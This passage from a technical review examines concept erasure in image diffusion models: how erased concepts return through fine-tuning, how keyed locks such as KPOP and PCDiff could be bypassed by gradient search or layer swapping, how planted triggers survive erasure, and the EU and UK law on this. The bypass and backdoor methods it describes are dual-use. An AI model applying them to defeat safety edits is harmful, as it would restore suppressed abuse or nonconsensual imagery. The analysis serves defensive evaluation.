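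The reversed-ESD results may be the weakest evidence that the concept had survived, although they look like the strongest. In the formula, $\theta$ appears to stand for the base model. If the target came from the model edited by ESD instead, adding the bracketed difference would push the model even further from churches, because ESD trained it so that this difference points away from them. A near-complete recovery therefore suggests that the base model supplied the target, although Liu and Zhang describe the signals as internal to the erased models. If so, the edited model relearned what a church looks like from the base model, and the result shows only that someone who already has the original model can easily undo the edit.

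DreamBooth doesn't need the base model to supply a target, but its example pictures add information from outside the model. The scores for individual objects suggest that this affects the results. After UCE and DreamBooth, the classifier recognised chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.25% for the base model, perhaps because the pictures stayed close to the training examples. Golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5% of pictures after UCE, but DreamBooth, which was meant to restore them, lowered this to 15.0%. The scores therefore partly measure how well DreamBooth suits each object.

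Fine-tuning also appeared to bring back erased artists' styles, but the reported scores are hard to trust. ESD lowered the CLIP similarity for Van Gogh from 0.189 to 0.055. Reversed ESD brought it back to 0.191 and DreamBooth raised it to 0.492. For Caravaggio, DreamBooth reached 0.971, far above the base model's 0.226 and higher than one would expect from CLIP when comparing a picture with its description. The paper also gives two different scores for Picasso's style in the same base model, 0.296 and 0.249.

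### LURE and the claim that any factor will do

In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a general account of recovery. They treat a generated image as the joint result of the text condition, the model's weights and the latent state, and claim to show theoretically that changing any one of them can bring back an erased concept. Experiments with learned text vectors and with inversion already support this for the text and the latent state, at least for some erasure methods. The theorem about recovery through the weights is the one relevant to fine-tuning.

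The theorem uses a function $\mathcal{F}(y_c, \theta, z)$ that measures how badly the model's output fits the concept's prompt $y_c$, with values near zero meaning a good fit. The stated assumption is that the denoiser is continuously differentiable in its weights. From this, Sun and colleagues infer that the matrices of second derivatives are invertible. They then give the change in weights that should restore the concept. With $\theta'$ and $z'$ for the edited model's weights and latent state, it is

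$$\delta_\theta = \mathcal{H}_\theta^{-1}\left[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{F}(y_c, \theta, z) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{F}(y_c, \theta', z')\right]$$

The inference doesn't hold. A continuously differentiable function need not have second derivatives, and if it has them, the matrix $\mathcal{H}_\theta$ need not be invertible. In Stable Diffusion it probably isn't. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ in an attention layer leaves the output unchanged, so at an optimum the function is flat in that direction and the matrix has no inverse. Even with an inverse, the formula would be exact only for a quadratic function, and at best a local approximation for a deep network.

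Even if the theorem were sound, it would show only that some change to the weights restores the concept, and we already know that undoing the edit does this, with $\delta_\theta = \theta - \theta'$. It would be more useful to know whether a small change is enough, but the theorem gives no bound on the size of the change or on the amount of training needed to find it.

The argument also doesn't depend on the model ever having learned the concept. If a network is large enough to draw churches, some setting of its weights draws them, and a suitable change reaches that setting even from random weights. The theorem shows at most that an optimum exists and can be reached, so it can't be used to tell whether a concept is dormant or was never there.

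LURE fine-tunes the edited model with the ordinary denoising loss on example pictures captioned with the concept's name. A second loss pushes the noise predictions for different concepts towards right angles to each other, which is meant to stop the restored concepts from interfering with one another. This is a strange objective, because two predictions for the same noisy array are estimates of the same noise. During generation, a further check keeps the picture close to the target concept. Sun and colleagues report that LURE restores several concepts in a single round of tuning, and they show examples for UCE, RECE and a newer method, SPEED. As with DreamBooth, the example pictures supply information about the concept.

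### Does fast relearning show that the concept was still there?

Liu and Zhang argue that if a few minutes of training bring churches back, the edit must have suppressed the concept without eliminating it. This assumes that a model without the concept couldn't have learned it as quickly, which is false in general. DreamBooth takes about five minutes to teach a model a dog it has never seen. Liu and Zhang took a similar time, four minutes, to recover an erased concept, although the hardware and the number of training steps differed.

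Restoring "church" differs from teaching a model one particular dog, as DreamBooth does, because churches are a category. Learning a category from a handful of pictures should be harder, so a restored model that draws many kinds of church unlike those in its fine-tuning pictures would be better evidence of retention than one that repeats its examples. Classifier accuracy doesn't measure this variety.

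As with inversion, the fair comparison is with a model trained without the concept. Let $A_{\text{edited}}(n)$ be the share of recognisable churches after $n$ steps of fine-tuning on a fixed set of pictures, and let $A_{\text{never}}(n)$ be the same for the model that never saw a church. The relevant quantity is

$$A_{\text{edited}}(n) - A_{\text{never}}(n)$$

early in training, before both models have learned the concept. A large gap would mean that the edited model had a head start. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Suriyakumar and colleagues make this comparison. The handwritten-digit models suggested for inversion would be an affordable way to try it. Another would be to take objects that the base model demonstrably can't draw, and compare how fast it learns them with how fast an edited model relearns churches.

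If an erased model relearned churches no faster than a model that had never seen one, that wouldn't prove the concept had been removed. ESD trains a model to steer away from the concept, and fine-tuning may have to undo that steering before any retained knowledge shows. The erased model could therefore start more slowly and still contain everything it needs to draw a church.

Resurgence largely avoids this objection. The fine-tuning pictures in the celebrity experiment showed ten other people, including Elizabeth Taylor, so they couldn't have taught the model the face of Andrew Garfield, one of the erased celebrities. When his face returns after this training, the information almost certainly came from the edited weights. The jump from 14.4% to 95.0% for ESD is therefore much better evidence of retention than DreamBooth's success, even though the training was less targeted. It also agrees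 with the noise-based probe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which recovered churches from ESD-edited models without any training.

### Can a developer prevent it?

A direct defence would make later fine-tuning part of the erasure objective. Let $T(\theta', D)$ be the weights that result when a user trains the edited model on a dataset $D$, and let $R$ measure how readily a model draws the erased concept. The developer could then look for weights that minimise

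$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[R\big(T(\theta', D)\big)\right] + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta')$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises damage to preserved concepts. Each update would simulate a short period of fine-tuning, check whether the concept came back, and adjust the starting weights so that it would come back less. This takes a lot of computation, because every update contains a training run of its own. The protection also extends only as far as the simulated datasets and training lengths resemble what users really do.

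Such a defence is more likely to work against resurgence than against deliberate restoration. A user who teaches the model a teapot doesn't need churches to return, so a model could learn the teapot well and still resist relearning churches. Deliberate restoration is harder to block because it uses the same tools as ordinary personalisation, a conflict that Liu and Zhang call the personalization–erasure paradox. A model that easily learns a new building from five photographs will probably learn a church from five photographs too. Against deliberate restoration, a defence can at most increase the number of pictures or the amount of training required.

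Irreversibility has become a research goal, as in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), but the word "robust" in this literature should be read carefully. Deng and colleagues' survey of related work groups eight papers as methods that resist adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning. One of them is RECE, which guards against other inputs but doesn't simulate fine-tuning. A developer worried about resurgence should look for tests in which the researchers trained the model after the edit.

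Developers can also run that test before a release, by fine-tuning the edited model on a few ordinary datasets and repeating the suppression tests. The datasets should include some material from the same domain as the erased concept, since that is where Suriyakumar and colleagues saw erased concepts return strongly. Users who fine-tune the model could repeat the tests afterwards, but they would need to know which concepts to look for. The developer can publish the names of erased objects and protected characters, but publishing the names of private individuals who asked to be erased would reveal what they wanted to keep private.

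## Can a hidden concept be reached without its key?

Anyone who has the weights can probably reach a hidden concept without its key, but this is an inference, not a test result. Bui and colleagues measured how often a model edited with KPOP draws a hidden object without a key and with the right key. They don't report trying a random key, a key trained for another concept, or a key that an outsider had searched for. Their results support the claim that hidden concepts are "inaccessible to the public through standard textual prompts", but not the broader claim of security, because people who download a model can also give it other inputs.

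### Searching for a substitute key

The default key has 591,360 numbers, too many to guess, but someone without it could start with a wrong key and improve it step by step. The noise prediction changes smoothly with the key, so a slightly wrong key produces a slightly wrong picture, and the gradient shows how to correct it. Bui and colleagues rely on this when they train the key by gradient descent. A password can't be found this way, because a guess that is wrong by one character fails completely and doesn't reveal which character to change.

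Someone with the edited weights and some pictures of churches could run a similar search:

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{p}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e, \mathbf{p}, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

This search is textual inversion with a larger block of numbers that enters the network at a different point. It doesn't need the base model, which the developer's own search compares with the edited model, because it compares the edited model's predictions with the noise added to the pictures.

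There are good reasons to expect that a learned vector could recover a concept hidden by KPOP without its key. Learned vectors often recovered concepts after UCE and ESD-x, even though neither method deliberately preserves a way to reach them. KPOP does, so at least one embedding is certain to work fairly well.

The 2025 version of KPOP also narrows the search for a key, because it keeps the key within a distance $\rho$ of the concept's own encoding, $c_e$. Anyone can compute $c_e$ for a concept such as "church" by running the word through the text encoder. This gives an outsider an obvious starting point, though how much it helps depends on the size of $\rho$. The simplest attempt would be to use copies of the encoded word as the key, which has no effect on the unedited model. Bui and colleagues could have checked in a few minutes whether this does anything useful after the edit.

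The key isn't unique either. Cross-attention sums the contributions of the key's 770 rows, so their order doesn't matter. Shuffling the rows gives another key that works exactly as well, and there are about $10^{1890}$ ways to shuffle them. An outsider needs to find only one of these keys, or a block of numbers close to one, which should work nearly as well.

The best counterargument is that the developer had an easier search, adjusting the key in small steps as the weights changed. An outsider sees only the finished model and has to find a working key from scratch, and that search can get stuck. For example, learned vectors were much less successful after ESD-u than after UCE. A substitute key might therefore restore churches much less often than the real one.

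Researchers could run the same search on a KPOP model and on a model trained without the restoring term ($\lambda = 0$). The difference in recovery would show how much that term helps people without the key recover the concept. For the version with one key per concept, researchers should also check whether the key for churches unlocks cassette players.

A developer might try to train the model to reject wrong keys by adding a term such as

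$$L_3 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{p}'}\left[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e, \mathbf{p}') - \epsilon_\theta(c_n)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $\mathbf{p}'$ is a wrong key and $c_n$ the neutral prompt. If the wrong keys are random, this will probably stop random keys and not much else, since a search doesn't produce random keys. The developer would have to search for keys that still work, train against them and repeat, as RECE and STEREO do for text. But the restoring term requires the right key to keep working, and a smooth network can't reject everything around it. At most, the developer could shrink the region of working keys and make it hard to find by following gradients.

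### When the base model is public

Bui and colleagues ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Anyone can download the original model, so KPOP can't stop people from generating the hidden concept without the key. It can still limit what a particular installation generates. For example, a school might put the edited version on computers where pupils can't install software, and give teachers the key.

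A lock on released weights can protect a concept only if people can't get the concept elsewhere. That might be true if a company never released its own model in unedited form. It might also be true if a developer fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw something new, such as an unreleased toy, that the public original can't draw.

Keeping the base model private is harder if the developer releases several editions of it. Suppose one customer's copy hides churches and another's hides cassette players. Together, the two customers can generate both concepts without a key. Deng and colleagues also cite research on recovering the weights a generative model had before fine-tuning, so the base may not stay secret once many versions are released.

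### Other places to keep the secret

KPOP's secret is an input. Other designs keep the secret elsewhere or have none, which changes what an attacker has to do.

SPM and Receler suppress a concept by adding a small component to the model. Keeping that component separate lets the developer easily switch the suppression on and off, but if the developer also releases it separately, anyone can remove it and get the base model back.

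If the added part is a LoRA, with thin matrices $B$ and $A$, merging it into the weights gives $W' = W + BA$. Users can then no longer delete it, but a person who has $B$ and $A$ can compute $W = W' - BA$. The LoRA file is now a key that restores the original model exactly, whereas KPOP's key restores it only approximately.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) develop a lock of this kind, called AdaLoc, for image classifiers and language models. They choose a small set of weights that the network depends on heavily and set them to zero in the copy that customers receive. The key lists the positions and missing values of these weights. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image test, falls to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. The owner's later updates change only the weights in the key, so customers need a new key but not a new model.

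KPOP has a basic limitation, which is that the released weights must still be able to draw the hidden concept. A key made of weights avoids this. A developer could in principle destroy the concept in the public copy, for example with gradient ascent, and give approved users the difference between the original and edited weights as the key. Recovering the concept without the key would then be as hard as recovering it from any other model edited that way. However, the edit would also damage other concepts in the public copy, as it does in those models, and if an approved user leaked the key, anyone could add it to the public copy to restore the whole base model.

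AdaLoc locks an entire network rather than a single concept, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on diffusion models. The attacker they consider can fine-tune the locked model on a limited amount of data. That attacker only needs to train replacement values that work well enough, not recover the originals. New keys also don't cancel old ones. Because the rest of the network never changes, a leaked key should still restore the version it was made for.

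### Credentials for good pictures

*PCDiff* (Gai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes picture quality depend on a 128-bit credential. It adds layers to the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of which converts the credential into a vector and uses it to adjust the image features. The modified model is trained to produce pictures that match the original model's when the credential is correct.

With a random credential, the pictures had artefacts and distorted colours but remained recognisable. In one configuration, the FID, measured against the original model's pictures, rose from 8.5 to 36.3. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-level similarity, fell from 28.0 to 24.6 decibels, meaning the squared error roughly doubled. This damage might deter a company from selling pictures made with a stolen model, but it wouldn't hide a concept, because a protected character in slightly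 wrong colours is still recognisable.

An attacker can avoid guessing the credential's 128 bits, which Gai and colleagues rightly call infeasible. The later layers receive only a vector computed from the credential, so an attacker could use gradients to search for a suitable vector directly. Gai and colleagues tested random credentials, removed layers, and tried to repair the pictures afterwards, but they didn't test this kind of search.

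An attacker can also try to remove the added layers. Gai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because most of the added layers have the same structure as the original ones, and they count the combinations an attacker would have to try as

$$\binom{m+2}{2} + (n+1)^3$$

where $m$ is the number of added middle blocks and $n$ the number of added upsampling layers. They describe the growth as exponential, but the formula is a polynomial. For their largest configuration, with $m = 18$ and $n = 7$, it gives $190 + 512 = 702$ combinations. Generating a batch of pictures with that configuration took about ten seconds on average, so if one batch is enough to judge each combination, the whole search takes about two hours.

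If the base model is public, even that is unnecessary. The training left the original decoder layers unchanged, so comparing the locked decoder with the published one would show which layers were added. Replacing the locked decoder with the published one would be even easier.

### Keys from a secret subspace

Anyone who intercepts a fixed key can reuse it, so *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) generates a new key for every use. The owner keeps a secret matrix $B$ with $m$ rows, draws random coefficients $\alpha$, and adds the key $k = \alpha^\top B$ to the network's internal activations or uses it to rescale them. Every valid key lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of $B$, where a random vector almost never falls. With 16 rows and keys of 768 numbers, on average 98% of a random vector's squared length lies outside the subspace.

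When keys come from a 16-dimensional subspace, changing them protects against interception only until someone collects 16 linearly independent keys. Those keys determine the whole subspace, so that person can then produce new valid keys.

Yan's experiments were on classifiers and language models, but they expose a problem that applies to other locks too. When training rewarded correct outputs with valid keys but didn't cover invalid keys, a classifier for everyday pictures often learned to ignore the key, which Yan calls key absorption. One version reached 90.4% accuracy with a valid key and 90.1% with a random one. Adding a "reject" class and training the network to choose it for random keys changed the accuracy to 90.3% with a valid key and zero with a random one.

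PCDiff's published training loss also covers only the correct credential, so key absorption may explain why its pictures stay largely intact when the credential is wrong. KPOP's training is better in this respect because it teaches the model to draw a neutral picture when there is no key, but it doesn't cover wrong keys either.

Yan makes no cryptographic claims for *SpanKey* and acknowledges that it fails if the weights leak and the attacker has a small amount of labelled data. Yan compares it with related work, including K-OTG, a lock for language models that scrambles the hidden states and unscrambles them for authorised users.

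The table compares the designs against an attacker who has the released files but not the secret. Except for Yan's result for SpanKey, the entries in the last column are inferences from how the locks work.

| Lock | What the developer withholds | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| KPOP | A block of input numbers | Search for another input |
| Separate eraser | Nothing | Remove the added part |
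| Merged LoRA | The LoRA's weights | Any method that recovers erased concepts |
| AdaLoc | Some of the network's weights | Train replacements |
| PCDiff | A 128-bit credential | Replace the decoder if the original is public |
| SpanKey | A set of directions | Fine-tune on a little labelled data |

### Servers and released weights

These weaknesses matter much less when the model runs on the developer's server. Ordinary software can check a user's account before the model receives the prompt. Users can submit only what the service accepts, usually text and perhaps an uploaded picture, so they can't compute gradients or insert numbers into a cross-attention layer. The company can also limit requests, keep a log and cancel accounts.

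In this arrangement the server provides the security, and a lock inside the model adds little. If the company uses KPOP anyway, it can keep the key on the server and withdraw someone's access without changing the model.

None of these controls remains after release. Users can repeat a search as often as their hardware allows without the developer finding out. Showing that a lock works on a server is therefore almost no evidence that it would still work after release.

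Protected hardware is an intermediate option that lets a customer run the model locally without being able to read the key. Wang and colleagues assume that a secure area of the processor stores the key and controls its release, while their lock covers the case in which the model's files leak without the key. The hardware's protection depends on keeping the unlocked weights inside it too, because a copy of them works without the key.

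### What the edit reveals

Even if nobody restores a hidden concept, the edited weights may reveal which concept it was. TRACER, the program that Deng and colleagues built for this in October 2026, starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between the edited and the base version of each matrix. The edit changes the response to an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, and the squared length of that change is

$$\|\Delta W x\|^2 = x^\top\left(\Delta W^\top \Delta W\right)x$$

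The matrix in brackets measures how strongly the edit affects each direction of the input. TRACER rescales these matrices so that heavily edited layers don't dominate, then adds up the matrices from layers that receive the same kind of input. Deng and colleagues call the sum, $G$, the edit's footprint.

Next, TRACER takes a list of words, which has to include the suppressed concepts. It runs each word through the network in a few plain sentences, such as "a photo of a church", and records the vectors that the edited layers receive. It reduces the components that most words have in common, because otherwise some words would match almost any footprint. It then measures how much of the footprint a set of words $S$ accounts for:

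$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{tr}(P_S\, G\, P_S)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

Here $P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the words' vectors. In the earlier two-dimensional example of a closed-form edit, without any rescaling, the erased input accounts for 64% of the footprint, its unprotected neighbour for 8% and the preserved input for none.

TRACER first picks the word that accounts for the most, then repeatedly picks the word that adds the most to those already chosen. If the edit suppressed five concepts, the best remaining candidate usually stops standing out after the fifth choice. TRACER uses this drop to estimate how many concepts the developer suppressed.

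Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and no others. They tested twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, with up to 20 objects erased at once. The standard candidate list contained 1,000 object names. For objects, accuracy was 100% in nearly every setting and never below 94%. The lowest figure was 92% for artists' styles and 90% for two video generators. The tables give both 94% and 100% for ESD with five erased objects, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

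Comparing pictures works much worse than TRACER. Deng and colleagues also generated pictures of each candidate before and after the edit and ranked the candidates by how much the concept had faded. For models in which ESD had erased five objects, the top five candidates in this ranking included only 16% of the erased objects on average, while TRACER's included all of them. Erasure also changes the pictures for many untargeted words, and evidently these words are easier to tell from the targets by using the model's weights.

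The results don't yet cover the most worrying case, in which a developer erases private individuals from a model at their request. Deng and colleagues left faces out of the evaluation because the methods they tried also damaged other content. A private person's name is also unlikely to appear on a general word list. But an extension of TRACER can assemble phrases of up to three words, and an attacker who suspects that particular people were erased could add their names to the list. Neither approach has been tested on people about whom the model has learned little.

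Deng and colleagues didn't test keyed hiding. KPOP changes the model's response to a concept's name much as ESD does, so it probably leaves a similar footprint, though the restoring term may alter it. If TRACER does work on KPOP, anyone with a public base model can both generate the hidden concepts and find out which ones the developer hid. The list of hidden concepts may itself be sensitive, for example if it shows which characters are in a licensing dispute.

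TRACER depends on comparing the edited model with its base, so a developer could block it by keeping the base private. If the base is public, the developer could suppress irrelevant concepts as decoys, but each decoy would risk further damage to the model. Training the edited model on other pictures would add unrelated changes to the weights, which might obscure the footprint. But it might also bring back the suppressed concepts, as such training did after several erasure methods.

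### Triggers planted before the edit

Developers often start from a model or a set of pictures that someone else prepared. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) show in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that this person could plant a hidden key by linking a concept to a trigger, an unrelated piece of text, before the developer erases the concept. The trigger may then still produce the concept after the concept's name no longer does.

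They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object, including birds and ships. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object, for the most persistent of the four kinds of tampering they tried. The classifier chooses among ten classes, so chance is about 10%.

| Erasure method | Object's name, clean model | Object's name, tampered model | Trigger, tampered model |
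|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19.0 | 25.7 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 14.8 | 16.3 | 70.8 |
| MACE | 15.1 | 19.2 | 73.5 |
| RECE | 10.9 | 11.7 | 94.4 |
| Receler | 14.3 | 14.1 | 34.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.5 | 25.3 | 61.6 |

A developer who tested only the object's name would notice little difference between the clean and the tampered models. Among the tampered models, RECE scored best on the name and worst on the trigger, even though it searches for other inputs that produce the concept. Its search evidently doesn't find a trigger with no natural connection to the name. Receler resisted the trigger best, but it also did a lot of damage to other concepts. In a separate experiment with celebrities, the detector recognised 67% of the people Receler should have preserved, compared with 92% for the unedited model.

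An attacker doesn't always need access to the model's weights to plant a trigger that survives erasure. A trigger planted by tampering only with the training data still worked in 92.7% of images after erasure with RECE, but AdvUnlearn removed triggers of this kind almost completely in the celebrity experiment. Braun and colleagues also found surviving triggers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, in a smaller test, in FLUX.1.

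A planted trigger is more dangerous than KPOP's key in one respect, because unlike the key, it is text that anyone can type into a prompt box. It therefore also works on a server if the company running it started from a tampered model. The trigger could also still work after a developer applies KPOP to such a model, since KPOP trains the neutral response only for the concept's name. This is also an inference, because Braun and colleagues tested only erasure methods.

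These results are weaker evidence about ordinary erased models. The tampering trains the network to produce the concept from the trigger, so it may create a second way to produce the concept that a clean model doesn't have. *Erased but Not Forgotten* is therefore best read as a study of what erasure fails to remove from a model that someone tampered with beforehand.

Detecting a trigger is difficult because it can be any text and there may be several. Braun and colleagues compared statistics of the weights with those of a clean copy, and found that one kind of tampering stood out clearly but the most persistent kind was harder to spot. A developer who has a clean copy can start from that instead. Downloading the model from its original publisher and verifying the file also helps, unless the publisher's own training data contained the trigger.

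Another defence is to monitor the network's internal activity while it generates pictures. In the celebrity experiment, a monitor called T2IShield separated prompts with and without a trigger with an AUC of about 90%, meaning that in a random pair with one of each, the prompt with the trigger got the higher suspicion score about nine times out of ten. If triggers are rare, however, false alarms could far outnumber real cases. For example, if one prompt in 100,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Monitoring also works only where the developer controls the code, so it can protect a model on the developer's server but not a downloaded one.

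Braun and colleagues suggest that developers test erasure by planting triggers themselves. They could link a trigger to a harmless object such as a ship, erase ships, and check whether the trigger still produces them. The same test would work for keyed hiding, with KPOP replacing the erasure method. Developers should run the test on a separate copy of the model, because a surviving trigger would leave a working backdoor in the tested copy.

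## When is hiding enough, and what do laws and developers require?

Hiding a concept may be enough for some content, even if a skilled person can probably recover it. How strong the protection must be depends on who could legitimately be given access to the concept, how much harm a single recovery would do, and whether the model runs on the developer's server or on users' machines.

| Content | Who could hold a key | Harm from one recovery | Hiding on a server | Hiding in released weights |
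|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Nobody | Severe | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Sexual images of a real adult | Nobody, unless that adult consents | Severe and hard to undo | Only with consent checks | Not enough |
| Protected characters and works | Licensees | Usually small, and money can compensate for it | Probably enough | Legally unsettled |
| Medical nudity and similar material | Clinicians, teachers, illustrators | Usually small | Enough, with output checks | Enough as a default setting, not as a barrier |

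The relevant laws are mostly new, and no court is known to have ruled in a case about a hidden concept. The claims below about how the law treats hiding are therefore inferences from rules and judgments about other matters.

### Sexual images of children and of real adults

Police and safety testers may need to know whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but they don't need developers to preserve that ability. Developers should therefore aim to destroy it or, better, never train on such material.

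The people a developer has to stop are also willing to retrain models, so an edit that stops only ordinary prompts does little against them. The UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026) describes offenders who train off-the-shelf models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material from the internet, found a webpage linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

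The same nude image of an adult can be legal or illegal depending on whether the person consented, and a model's weights don't record consent. A key that restores nudity would work with any face. Erasing people's names from the model doesn't prevent nonconsensual images either, because an editing app can start from an uploaded photograph of someone the model has never seen. A hosted service can at least ask for proof of consent before it processes an upload.

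### The EU ban

The amended AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026), the ban covers placing such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban begins to apply.

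According to the law firm Cooley, the intimate-image ban covers realistic material showing an identifiable person and applies differently to providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use one. The Act does not count people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so making such a picture privately at home is a matter for national criminal law.

The ban seems to depend on more than what a system can generate. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that the provisional deal of May 2026 covered both marketing a system for the purpose of creating such content and marketing one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes the adopted ban as covering more than systems designed for that purpose. A general image generator that somebody could misuse is therefore probably lawful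 if its provider took reasonable safety measures. The exact wording will matter, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the final text defines what triggers the ban in more detail than either the Council's or the Parliament's draft did.

It is unclear which weight edits would count as reasonable. A regulator might reject an edit that a published method can reverse in minutes. But no published edit has been shown to withstand every kind of fine-tuning, so a provider could argue that nothing better was available, especially if it had also filtered its training data. Keyed hiding of banned content would be harder to defend, because the provider would have deliberately built in a way to recover it.

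The Act treats a bare model as a component of an AI system, not as a system in itself, so someone who publishes only weights might argue that the ban applies to whoever builds an app around them. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, criticizes lawmakers for rushing the ban and for still letting companies export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

### Two British offences

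In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a thing "made or adapted for use for" creating child sexual abuse images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years. The provision had not come into force by late August 2026.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the thing for. According to the government's factsheet, it "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. However, a "thing" includes any information in electronic form. A LoRA or key file that restores a model's suppressed ability to generate abuse material would therefore seem to fit the definition, even though neither can generate images without the model.

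A separate offence under section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that they had done so. The maximum sentence is three years. Defendants are not liable if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using it to make images of a person without that person's consent.

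That defence could affect how developers release weights. If a general-purpose model did fall within the offence, an output filter that users can delete would probably not amount to all reasonable steps when the developer could also have filtered the training data or edited the weights. Keyed hiding would look weak for the same reason, at least without tests of how easily someone can get round it. A developer who runs the model on a server could cite account checks, logs and a filter that users can't remove.

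### Who may test a model for illegal content?

Researchers test erasure on churches and cassette players partly because those pictures are harmless. They can't lawfully generate child abuse material to measure how often erasure fails, so evidence about this most serious concept has to come from substitutes.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a power, also in force since 29 June 2026, to create a defence for authorised testers. It covers both investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material and testing whether the technology can create it. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says possible testers include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, also lists extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images among the material covered in *Letter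 from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

The Act's testing defence may leave a gap for tests of erasure. The list of offences it can cover includes those on child abuse generators and creating fake intimate images, but not the offence of making or supplying intimate-image generators. Testers who only run someone else's model may not need a defence to that offence, because it doesn't cover possession. But testers have to adapt the model themselves to find out whether a suppressed concept returns after fine-tuning. They might then have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, unless ministers use their power to extend the list.

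### Are the weights a copy?

If a model hides a protected character, a licensee is an obvious choice to hold the key that restores it. One unlicensed picture usually does limited damage, and a court can award money for it, so a developer may accept hiding that stops most people from generating the character. Artists' styles are a less clear case, because copyright generally protects particular works and not a style as such.

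The harder legal question is whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works. If they do, hiding a concept could leave an infringing copy in every downloaded model. Courts in London and Munich answered this question differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Mondaq reports that the High Court accepted that an intangible item such as a model can be an "article" under the law, but held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The court found as a fact that the weights never contained or stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

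The judgment is weaker evidence about what weights contain than it sounds, because Getty hadn't argued that the model was or included a copy of its works, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Getty argued that the statute didn't require a copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

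The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics in the Munich Regional Court. The court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that their parameters were therefore a reproduction, even if they stored the words only as probabilities. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining, and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

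The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, a music generator. GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but not its melody or harmony, and Suno produced recognisable versions. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the court found all six songs "reproducibly contained" in the models. This decision can also be appealed.

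### What the rulings imply for a hidden work

Under the English reasoning as it stands, hiding a work makes no difference to this claim, because the weights were never an infringing copy. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* explains that, under the Munich reasoning, a stored work counts as a copy even when users can't see it, as long as a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Hiding might therefore matter in Munich, because that prompt returns something else once a developer has hidden the work.

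A rights holder could reply, with good reason, that the work is still stored and that the same simple prompt retrieves it once the key is in place. Keeping a key also shows that the developer knows this. A developer who had erased the work by avoidance would still face the argument about storage, but the claimant would have no working key to demonstrate in court. Until a court considers such a case, we can only guess which side would win.

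Characters add another difficulty because an image model may have learned one from thousands of pictures without storing any one of them, whereas both Munich cases concerned particular songs that the models reproduced closely. The question may reach court. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) reports that Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, has threatened to sue AI firms over generated images of the character and has proposed doing so in Germany.

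Erasing or hiding a concept does not undo copying done during training. DATEV, a German service provider for tax advisers and lawyers, reports that the court found Suno liable for copying the songs in training and for reproducing them in the model and the outputs.

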